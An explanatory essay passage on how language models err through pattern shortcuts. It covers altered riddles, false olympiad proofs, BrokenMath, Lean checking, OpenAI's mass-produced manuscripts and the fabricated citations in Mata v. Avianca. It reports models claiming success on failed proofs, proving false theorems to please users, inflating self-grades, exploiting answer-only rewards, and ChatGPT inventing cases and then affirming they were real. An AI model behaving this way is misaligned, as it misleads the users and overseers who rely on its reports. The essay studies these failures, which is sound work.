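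These rates don't show how often the models make such mistakes in ordinary use. GPT wrote the questions, Claude checked them, and the researchers removed any that made the constraint too explicit. Gemini helped write the scientist questions, which makes its lead there hard to interpret. The everyday questions are still better evidence than the car wash question alone, because no model could have learned 500 new scenarios from a viral post.

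Errors of this kind are also hard to detect from a model's internal activity. Hu and colleagues tried this with three detectors on a small Llama model's answers to the scientist questions, and the AUROCs were only 0.57 to 0.66. Cheang and colleagues also found that probes do poorly on errors driven by an association. A detector that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles scored 0.99, but it had information that the others lacked.

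### Riddles without a trick

Familiar riddles provide another test, because a small change can remove the trick but keep the form. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The traditional answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is simply the day after he arrived.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, ten times each, and 100 people on 30 pairs of riddles, each pair made up of a real riddle and an altered version. The models were right on 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right, compared with 50.5% of the real ones. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick.

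Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped the most, from 98.8% on the original riddles to 30.1% on the altered ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 91.1% to 43.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%. Larger models did not always do better, as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 61.6% on the altered riddles, about twice Opus's score.

To test whether memorization was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memorized answers interfere with reading the question. But Gemini, which had memorized as many riddles as Opus, rarely gave the original answer to an altered riddle,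 so memorization does not always lead to this mistake.

The experiment's setup and some of its riddles probably made the models look worse. None of the models used extended thinking, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to work anything out. Some of the altered riddles are also strange. The intended answer to "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?" is a locksmith or anyone with keys, but a reader could reasonably suspect a trick.

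Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that it is sensible to expect a trick, because text that looks like a riddle nearly always has one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the content calls for a trick. Both points seem right. In the earlier example, the prior odds in favour of a trick are reasonable, and the error is giving too little weight to the word "Monday".

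### One odd element on a web page

A similar error occurs when the pattern is in the prompt. Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Pattern over Pixels*, took 30 real web pages with repeated elements, such as a stack of equally wide boxes, and changed the width of one element or the size of one piece of text. They showed five models a screenshot and the page's code, with the altered value blanked out, and asked for the missing value. The code gave 100% for all the other elements, while the right answer was 80%, 90%, 110% or 120%.

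On average, the models gave 100% as their answer for 69.8% of the altered boxes and 80.2% of the altered text. They found the right value for only 21.2% of the boxes and 7.9% of the text. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on boxes, with 68.6% correct, but got only 13.9% correct on text.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated a box's width at about 118%, rounded it to 120% and then answered 100% to match the others. Nguyen and colleagues classified 237 wrong answers that came with an explanation. In 14.8% of them, the model described the difference and then overrode it, as in this example. In 59.1%, it described the odd element as looking the same as its neighbours, and in 26.2% it referred only to the code. Claude Opus 4.6 overrode the difference more often, at 45.5%, but that figure comes from only 22 explanations.

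These categories are only a rough guide to the cause, because the models' explanations may not reflect how they reached their answers. A model that writes "it looks the same" may have missed the difference, or it may have chosen 100% first and then described the picture to match. The instruction to give the value that would "recreate" the group of elements in the design may also have encouraged the error.

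The models gave the default answer for 50.7% of boxes at 80% width, but for 82.2% at 110%, where the change is smaller and harder to see. Bayes' rule would predict this difference if models weigh the evidence against the pattern. The difference conflicts with the assumption that evidence in the prompt leaves the odds unchanged.

### Two earlier disputes about pattern matching

The argument over whether such errors show that models cannot reason began before these tests. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school maths problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further, by up to 65%, when they added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average".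 The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis.

In *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Ivanova and colleagues replied that much of the variation between versions was no larger than chance would produce, and that the new problems tended to use larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. This weakens the result for changed numbers more than the one for irrelevant clauses. The kiwi problem resembles the car wash question because a number in a maths problem is usually needed to solve it.

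*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, caused a larger dispute. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero, and the models wrote less reasoning even though their length limit allowed more.

Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so 15 disks need 32,767 moves, and listing them all can take more text than a model can write in one response. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the test also had no solution. Lawsen later said the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about impossible puzzles was correct.

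*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) partly supported both sides. Models handled very large river crossing puzzles when the tests included only solvable ones. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves, so the length limit cannot be the whole explanation.

Part of the collapse is accumulated error. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake only about 36% of the time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves, had several model calls vote on each one, and got all 1,048,575 moves right. A collapse on long puzzles is therefore poor evidence that a model can't follow the rule, although it shows that a single long reply can be unreliable.

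### People, longer reasoning and unfamiliar puzzles

Much of this argument assumes that people do not make the same mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested that assumption with short everyday scenarios. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. When asked whether the soup gets warmer or colder, people often chose "warmer", although it gets colder. In another, people tended to say that a wagon moves when someone sitting inside it pushes on it.

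The 142 participants were right 71% of the time, and errors across 46 models tended to fall on the same items. Participants in a second group of 70 often repeated their errors when they saw the same question again, and they gave reasons for their wrong answers, so carelessness alone does not explain the mistakes.

The researchers also altered the activity of neurons in models. They found that some neurons responded to the abstract structure of a scenario and others to its particular content. The content-sensitive neurons were mainly responsible for the resemblance to people. This fits the weak reading of "pattern completion", in which models can learn abstract procedures as well as surface associations. It also means that a shortcut error is not good evidence that a system lacks abstract knowledge, unless we draw the same conclusion about people.

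The resemblance was weaker for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which scored 90% and 87%, well above the human average. People and models also erred in opposite directions on the altered riddles. People seem to fall back on a literal reading, while models fall back on an answer that was common in their training data. Because these shortcuts come from different experience, a person checking a model's answer may not anticipate where it will go wrong.

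Longer reasoning reduces many of these errors. On the scientist questions, it cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%. It helped GPT-5.2 only slightly, and Gemini did slightly worse with it. On the altered web pages, the general-purpose GPT-5.3 gave the default answer 93.2% of the time with no reasoning and about 40% of the time with a moderate amount. Beyond that point, more reasoning made little difference, and accuracy levelled off at about 21%. The model chose how long to reason in that experiment, so some of the difference could come from the pages rather than the reasoning.

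Puzzles designed to be new provide the strongest evidence that models do more than repeat familiar patterns. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. Leading models scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, but the best scores rose steeply over the following months.

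Stored answers are unlikely to explain that rise. But a game with unknown rules obviously requires the player to work something out. The car wash question seems to need no thought, so even a model that can reason well may answer it without reasoning.

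## Mathematical proofs that read well and are wrong

Each statement in a mathematical proof has to follow from earlier ones, so a single bad step can leave the conclusion without support, however well the rest reads. In spring 2025, expert graders gave most leading models less than 5% for their proofs in a national contest. The best model scored 98% on the following year's contest, and in October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of machine-written manuscripts on open research problems. But models were still writing confident proofs of false statements in 2026, so readers need a way to tell valid proofs from invalid ones.

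### A proof about the wrong polynomial

Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high-school students, is about polynomials, expressions such as x² − 3x + 2. The roots of a polynomial are the values of x that make it zero, in this case 1 and 2. In the problem, P is a polynomial of degree n with real coefficients and n different roots, none of them zero, and k is a positive whole number smaller than n. Contestants may assume that whenever a real polynomial a_k x^k + … + a_1 x + a_0 divides P, at least one of the coefficients a_0 to a_k is zero. They must prove that P has a root that is not a real number.

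Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, answered with a proof by contradiction, which Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, reprint. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Suppose all the roots of P are real.
2. Let the roots be 1, 2, …, n, so that P(x) = c(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − n).
3. Then (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − k) divides P.
4. Because 1, 2, …, k are all positive, multiplying this out gives coefficients that alternate in sign, and none of them is zero.
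5. This contradicts the property, so P must have a root that is not real.

Step 2 fails because P is given in the problem, so the person writing the proof can't choose its roots. The argument shows only that one particular polynomial lacks the property, not that every polynomial with real roots does.

The step looks acceptable because proofs contain many similar choices that are allowed. In step 3, for example, the writer may pick a convenient divisor of P because the property covers all of them. Mathematicians also replace a general case with a special one when they can show that the general case follows from it. Steps 3 and 4 are correct for the polynomial in step 2, and the conclusion is true, so a reader who skims will find little to object to.

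One way to find the gap is to look for a condition that the argument never uses, which here is that k is smaller than n. The same five steps would go through with k equal to n, but the claim is then false. An example is P(x) = x² − 1 with k = 2. The only divisors of P with an x² term are constant multiples of x² − 1, which have no x term, so P has the property. Yet both of its roots, 1 and −1, are real.

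A correct proof takes k + 1 of the real roots and, for each one, multiplies the linear factors of the other k. Each product divides P, so each has a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients can't be zero, which leaves k − 1 places for the zeros of k + 1 products, so two of the products must have a zero in the same place. Comparing those two shows that the product of their shared factors has two zero coefficients in a row, which is impossible for a polynomial whose roots are real, distinct and nonzero.

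Claude 3.7 Sonnet got closer to this proof but made an error that is harder to notice. It compared two such products and showed that if both had a zero in the same place, one coefficient of a smaller polynomial must be zero. It then wrote that "continuing this logic" would make all the coefficients zero. The argument doesn't support this, and with only two products the zeros could be in different places.

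### What expert graders found

Petrov and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, with four attempts at each. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release and added others later. Each of the four graders had been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two graders independently marked each solution out of seven, giving partial credit for particular steps. For Problem 1, which asks about the digits of a large number, a solution earned one point for finding a formula for each digit, three for rearranging it into a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound and one for finishing the argument.

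The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 12.6 points out of 42 (30%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. On Problem 2, no model averaged more than half a point.

The graders sorted the first error in each solution into four classes: faulty logic, unproven assumptions, a wrong overall strategy, and mistakes in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common. Some solutions, especially from o3-mini, called a crucial step trivial instead of proving it. Calculation was mostly reliable, although the original DeepSeek-R1 rejected a correct case in Problem 5 after computing a sum as 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016.

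Human contestants who fail usually know that they haven't solved the problem, but the models almost always claimed success. The graders noted two exceptions, both attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous proof. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could not complete a proof, it often cited theorems that do not seem to exist, and in one solution to Problem 6 it attributed a lemma to a paper with an emoji in its title.

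Scores rose quickly after that. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A member of the Lean community (2025) noted that OpenAI's model had used no tools or internet access. In December, official graders of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, marked solutions they knew came from language models. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a system built on DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human participants.

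The same researchers tested newer models on the 2026 USAMO, and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%. They report that the best model released before the 2025 contest scored just under 5% on it, a comparison that excludes Gemini 2.5 Pro. They acknowledge that six problems are too few to rank models reliably, but the overall improvement is far too large to be chance.

### Asking for a proof of something false

Olympiad problems require proofs of true statements, so a model that assumes a proof exists will always be right. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) uses false statements instead. The researchers collected more than 600 problems from 2025 contests and had GPT-5-mini turn them into false but plausible theorems, using the known solutions as a guide. An IMO medallist then refined or discarded the results, leaving 504.

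One of their examples is an altered version of USAMO Problem 2, which keeps the conditions but asks for a proof that all roots of the polynomial P are real. P(x) = x² + 1 with k = 1 is a counterexample. No real polynomial of degree 1 divides it, so it meets the conditions, but its roots are i and −i.

GPT-5 did best of the ten models in the study but still "proved" the false theorem 29.0% of the time. The rate was 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.6% for o4-mini and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Another language model classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels in 95% of 250 cases.

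Models were usually more likely to accept a false theorem when they couldn't solve the original problem. On the problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it couldn't. But mathematical ability is only partial protection. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved the third-highest share of the original problems, yet accepted the highest share of the false versions.

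Petrov and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning that the model agrees with a claim because the user made it. Another of their experiments suggests that this is at most part of the cause. When they edited conversations so that the false theorem seemed to be the model's own, the rates rose by as much as 15.6 percentage points. A simpler explanation is that in most of the text that models learn from, "prove that" is followed by a true statement and its proof. A model given a false theorem would then tend to produce a proof, much as it tends to answer anything that looks like a riddle as if it had a trick.

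Telling models to check the statement first helped, with DeepSeek-V3.1's rate falling by 34.1 percentage points. But much of the improvement came from answers in which the model proved the original, true theorem without pointing out that the user's version was wrong, so the user could easily go on believing the false one. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on thousands of examples of good behaviour only reduced its rate from 55.6% to 51.0%.

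*Beyond Benchmarks* includes a similar test, called BrokenArXiv, for newer models. Its 87 false statements are altered versions of claims in the abstracts of research papers from February to April 2026. A model passes if it says it can't prove the statement or says the statement is false.

| Model | USAMO 2026 | Passed on false research claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
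| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 9.2% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs, but it claimed to prove 62.3% of the false statements. The table shows that skill at proving true theorems is a poor guide to whether a model will notice a false statement. It doesn't show that models have become worse, because these false statements are harder than the ones in *BrokenMath*. The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that the problem can shrink quickly, although by spring 2026 it had done so in only one of these models.

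### Rewarding the answer or the steps

A model can learn what proofs look like without learning to write valid ones. Phrases such as "suppose, for contradiction" appear in proofs on every subject, so they are easy to predict. Whether two particular lines contradict each other is harder to predict because it depends on details that differ from proof to proof. Pretraining also gives little weight to the tokens that decide whether a proof is valid. A minus sign may be one token among a thousand, so a model that often gets it wrong has only a slightly higher average loss.

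Later training can correct this only if the reward depends on the steps. Petrov and colleagues note in *Proof or Bluff?* that common methods for training reasoning models reward a final answer that software can extract and compare with the right one. On USAMO Problem 5, such a reward would accept a correct answer even if the proof were wrong. The problem asks for every positive whole number k such that, for every n, the kth powers of the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle add up to a multiple of n + 1. The answer is all even k. Row 2 is enough to rule out odd k, because its numbers are 1, 2, 1 and their kth powers add up to 2 + 2^k, which is divisible by 3 only when k is even.

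One line of arithmetic therefore rules out the odd numbers, and a guess that all the even ones work completes the answer. A grader who checked only the final answer would give this full marks, so guessing would be rewarded for the same reason it is on tests with no penalty for wrong answers. The hard part is proving that the even numbers always work, and none of the 11 models averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven on this problem.

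The training also left the models with a habit of boxing their final answers, as such training requires. They often did this even when a problem asked only for a proof. QwQ correctly concluded that the answer to Problem 5 was all positive even numbers. It then incorrectly wrote that the problem required a boxed answer, and boxed the number 2.

Rewarding correct final answers favours sound reasoning on average, because sound working reaches the right answer to a hard problem more often than unsound working does. But the reward can't penalize a gap in the reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged, and a proof problem has no final answer to check. Petrov and colleagues did not train models under different rewards, so they did not measure the link between answer-based rewards and false proofs, though it is a reasonable inference.

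Step-level grading, in which a grader checks each part of the argument, would catch the shortcut in Problem 5. It is expensive when the graders are experts, so researchers have tried using models instead. In the 2025 study, o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the human graders gave them 0.9. By 2026 the best model graders were much better. GPT-5.4 graded USAMO solutions from itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its scores were all within one percentage point of the final human-reviewed scores. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66.1%, while the reviewed score was 47.0%. A developer who used such a grader as a training reward would also reward any errors the grader missed.

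### Models as checkers of proofs

A grader should also be able to identify what is wrong with a step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on writing proofs, checking them, restoring hidden parts and filling gaps. The problems use abstract symbols, so knowing many theorems doesn't help, and the notation is simple enough to explain in a short prompt. A program checks the results and finds the first substantive error, without counting small slips in notation as bad logic.

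Some of the models' explanations of their judgements contradicted themselves. The standard for a correct step shifted, and some verdicts reversed partway through the output. A detailed account of an error is therefore weak evidence that the error exists. Models can fabricate such an account just as they can fabricate a proof, so a user who asks a model to check a valid proof may receive a fluent objection to a correct step.

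Models also made errors in their own proofs that they could recognize elsewhere. For example, a model might reject the invalid inference from "if A then B" and "B" to "A" when shown it alone, but still rely on it in the middle of a long proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found this kind of inconsistency even in top models. Similarly, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models could identify their own illogical steps in a separate conversation. Checking each step in isolation should therefore catch some errors, but not those the model also misses in isolation.

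The models often had a good overall plan for a proof but failed to carry it out. Good scores on final answers did not guarantee skill at either planning or carrying out proofs. o4-mini had a reported 99.5% on the AIME, a contest with numerical answers, but it was usually in the bottom half of the 24 models. On one proof-writing task, it scored 6%, while o3 scored 22%.

### Checking every step with Lean

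Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from existing definitions and results. In a Lean version of Flash Thinking's argument, the theorem would already include P and its roots. Treating those roots as 1, 2, …, n would require a proof that they have those values, and no such proof exists. The kernel would therefore reject step 2, even though it sounds natural in English.

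This strictness also exposes errors in work by people. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026), researchers translated a published theorem from quantum complexity theory into Lean. The printed version required one quantity to be at least md, but a later step needs it to be at least 400md. With this and a few other repairs, the theorem's conclusion held. *KAPPA* (2026) combined Lean with model agents to check statistics papers whose authors later published corrections. Given only the uncorrected versions, the system found known errors, including one in a proposition about comparing forecasts.

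Lean proofs are much harder to produce than written ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* asked models for Lean proofs of 41 theorems from recent papers, and the best models proved 17.1% of them. Some of these theorems may need thousands of lines of code, which partly explains the low score.

The researchers also had a human expert check every formal statement before the test, because the kernel doesn't check whether the code states the intended theorem. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, and subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 5 is 0. The statement "n − 5 is at least 0 for every n" is therefore an easy theorem in Lean, although most readers would call it false. A formal statement can also accidentally contain contradictory conditions. Any conclusion can be proved from those, and the kernel will accept the proof.

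A written proof can also differ from the code released with it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions, and released a Lean proof with it. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the result but not the written argument that mathematicians have been trying to follow.

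### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Language models can produce new mathematics as well as false proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, presented results on ten long-standing open problems. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports no confirmed substantive error in any of the principal results, although one reviewer could not consider some of the work in Chapter 8 fully checked. Since the problems were open, the model can't simply have copied finished solutions from its training text.

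The audit also had to withdraw one of its own criticisms. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol in a Chapter 6 formula, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. As a result, an early review wrongly reported that a condition in that chapter was the wrong way round.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger set of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without one could contain errors. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted on 10 October that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the intended problems.

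OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting some statements. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The three withdrawals are less than half a percent of the 722 papers, but this is only a minimum error rate because mathematicians had barely started reading them.

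The independent assessments reported by late November were mostly incomplete. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the majority that had no Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. The advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

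Checking is slow partly because the manuscripts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Bad writing doesn't make a proof wrong, and the false proof about polynomials was clearly written, but a false proof takes longer to refute when it is hard to read.

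Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles. It released the argument with a Lean proof. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the reviewers include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, and that they stressed that taking part does not certify the result. OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has not published the 1,147-page proof, so other mathematicians can't check it.

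It is also unclear how often the model's proofs fail. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 families, or about 9%. Sutherland wants the company to also release the problems the model did not solve. The outputs for those problems would be especially useful, because they would show whether the model reported that it was stuck or wrote convincing proofs that OpenAI later rejected.

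## Court filings with invented precedents

Checking whether a court decision exists takes less expertise than refuting a false proof. It usually takes a minute, because a published decision has a citation that gives the volume and page where it appears. Lawyers have still cited decisions invented by chatbots in court filings, and by October 2026 a public database listed more than 2,000 rulings about such material. *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit over an injured knee, made the problem famous.

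### The bankruptcy argument in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit him on a flight from El Salvador. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty that covers injuries on international flights, sets a two-year limit for filing suit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

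Schwartz had always practised in state courts and knew little about the treaty or federal bankruptcy law. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal decisions, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be a kind of "super search engine". Judge Castel quotes the prompts in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant", where "tolled" means paused. It replied with general remarks and the conclusion he wanted, but cited no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law", to "show me specific holdings" and to "show me more cases", and it invented cases. These requests presuppose that supporting cases exist, much as "prove that" presupposes that a theorem is true.

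Schwartz cited the cases in a filing dated 1 March without having the full text of any of them. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who was admitted to that court, signed it after checking the style. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases and that the few they found did not support the argument. The court searched too, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. He filed what Schwartz had for eight of them, mostly excerpts. Schwartz and LoDuca later admitted that ChatGPT had generated six of the eight.

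A close reading of the excerpts would have raised suspicion. "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" starts as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, who was refused a seat on an overbooked flight from Bangkok, and stops without a conclusion. "Petersen v. Iran Air" cites itself as a precedent. Castel calls the legal analysis in "Varghese" gibberish, although he acknowledges that the invented decisions have some surface traits of real ones.

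Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was a real case and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them on the commercial legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May he presented this exchange as evidence that ChatGPT had misled him, but in June he said he had already suspected the cases were fake when he asked. Castel counted the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

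No matter when the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, the reply was a very weak check. Nothing in the court's account suggests that ChatGPT looked anything up. It generated its answer from a conversation in which it had already described the case in detail, and a confirmation is a likely continuation of such a conversation.

In June 2023 Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge to whom ChatGPT had falsely attributed an opinion. He did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool. He penalized them mainly for standing by the cases after their opponent and the court had questioned them. The lawyers hired to defend them also cited three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their brief, but soon corrected it.

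### Why a citation is easy to imitate

ChatGPT cited "Varghese" as 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), meaning a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, printed in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series at page 1339. Castel checked what is printed at the locations cited for the fake cases, and some of his results are below.

| Invented case | Invented citation | Real case at that place |
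|---|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines | 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | J.D. v. Azar (D.C. Cir. 2019) |
| Miller v. United Airlines | 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | Greenleaf v. Garlock (3d Cir. 1999) |
| Petersen v. Iran Air | 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | United States v. ISS Marine Services (D.D.C. 2012) |
| Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp. | 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | Gibbs v. Maxwell House (11th Cir. 1984) |

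Castel's opinion covers nine false citations that lead to a different, real case, including six inside the text of "Varghese". The opinion gives the real case's year for eight of them, and the false citation has the same year each time. The court matches in five of the nine.

This pattern fits the account of guessed birthdays. A model can learn which volume belongs to which year without remembering any particular case, because every genuine citation repeats that regularity. But it is an arbitrary fact which case is on page 1339, and ChatGPT got it wrong. The judges fit the same pattern. All three on the "Varghese" panel exist, but only two sit on the Eleventh Circuit, while the third sits on the Fifth.

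This correct detail persuades readers who do not look the case up because it used to be good evidence that a case was real. A person who cites page 1339 has nearly always had the decision open, and a lawyer who forged one would risk their career for an argument that the other side could easily expose. A language model can produce the volume, page and court as easily as any other words. Schwartz said in June 2023 that the fake cases had party names, judges from the right places and detailed facts, and that he couldn't fathom that ChatGPT had made up several of them.

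### Real cases that do not say what the filing claims

Looking up a citation catches an invented case, but not a real case cited for something that isn't in it. "Varghese" contains both kinds of error, and some in between. For example, it cites "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines" as a 2008 decision of the Eleventh Circuit. The Supreme Court did issue a decision of that name, but in 1996, and it is about damages for the loss of a relative.

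Other cases cited in "Varghese" have the correct name and citation but do not support the points they are cited for. For example, ChatGPT cited *In re Rimstat* in a discussion of how bankruptcy pauses other lawsuits, a subject the real decision does not discuss. The decision is about punishing lawyers for misconduct under Rule 11, the same rule under which Castel punished Schwartz and LoDuca. A search for *In re Rimstat* brings up a genuine decision on the right page, so a hurried reader would accept the citation. To find the error, someone has to read the decision and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

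The main technical remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of real documents, places the passages it finds in the model's prompt, and asks the model to answer from them. The model can then copy a case's name and citation instead of guessing them, which should prevent most invented cases. But it still writes the sentence about the case token by token, and the method doesn't guarantee that the sentence matches the passage. The search can also return a decision that shares the question's vocabulary but concerns a different point of law, or one that a later court has overruled.

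Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools of this kind in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so their figures include misused real cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* gives the resulting rates as 17% to 33%. The tools have changed since the tests, so we can infer little from these rates about how often a current product fails. But they show that access to real documents didn't by itself solve the problem. UNC Law Library cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 decision by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, as a more recent example.

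Court rules have started to distinguish inventing a case from misusing one. UNC Law Library quotes a 2026 change to one US state's rules that requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A program can check whether an authority exists by searching a database, but accurate citation is harder to check automatically, since a quotation can be word for word correct and still come from a passage that describes the losing side's argument.

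The fake cases have also made searching by name less reliable. Castel appended the text of "Varghese" to his opinion, so the name now appears in a real federal court document. Legal databases have had to decide how to display fake citations when a real decision quotes them.

### More than 2,000 decisions

Estimates of the problem's scale usually come from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. The Decoder reported in *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* that it held 129 cases from 12 countries in about May 2025. A copy from April 2026 gives Charlotin's count as 1,352. By 12 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company with a blog on legal AI. The count grew about seventeenfold in a year and a half. Charlotin added just over 30 cases in May 2025 and an average of nearly 140 a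 month from April to October 2026.

Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up. An opponent's accusation isn't usually enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed, which he describes as a judgement call. A few entries may therefore be ordinary human errors. Most entries involve fake citations, but the database also covers other kinds of AI-generated argument.

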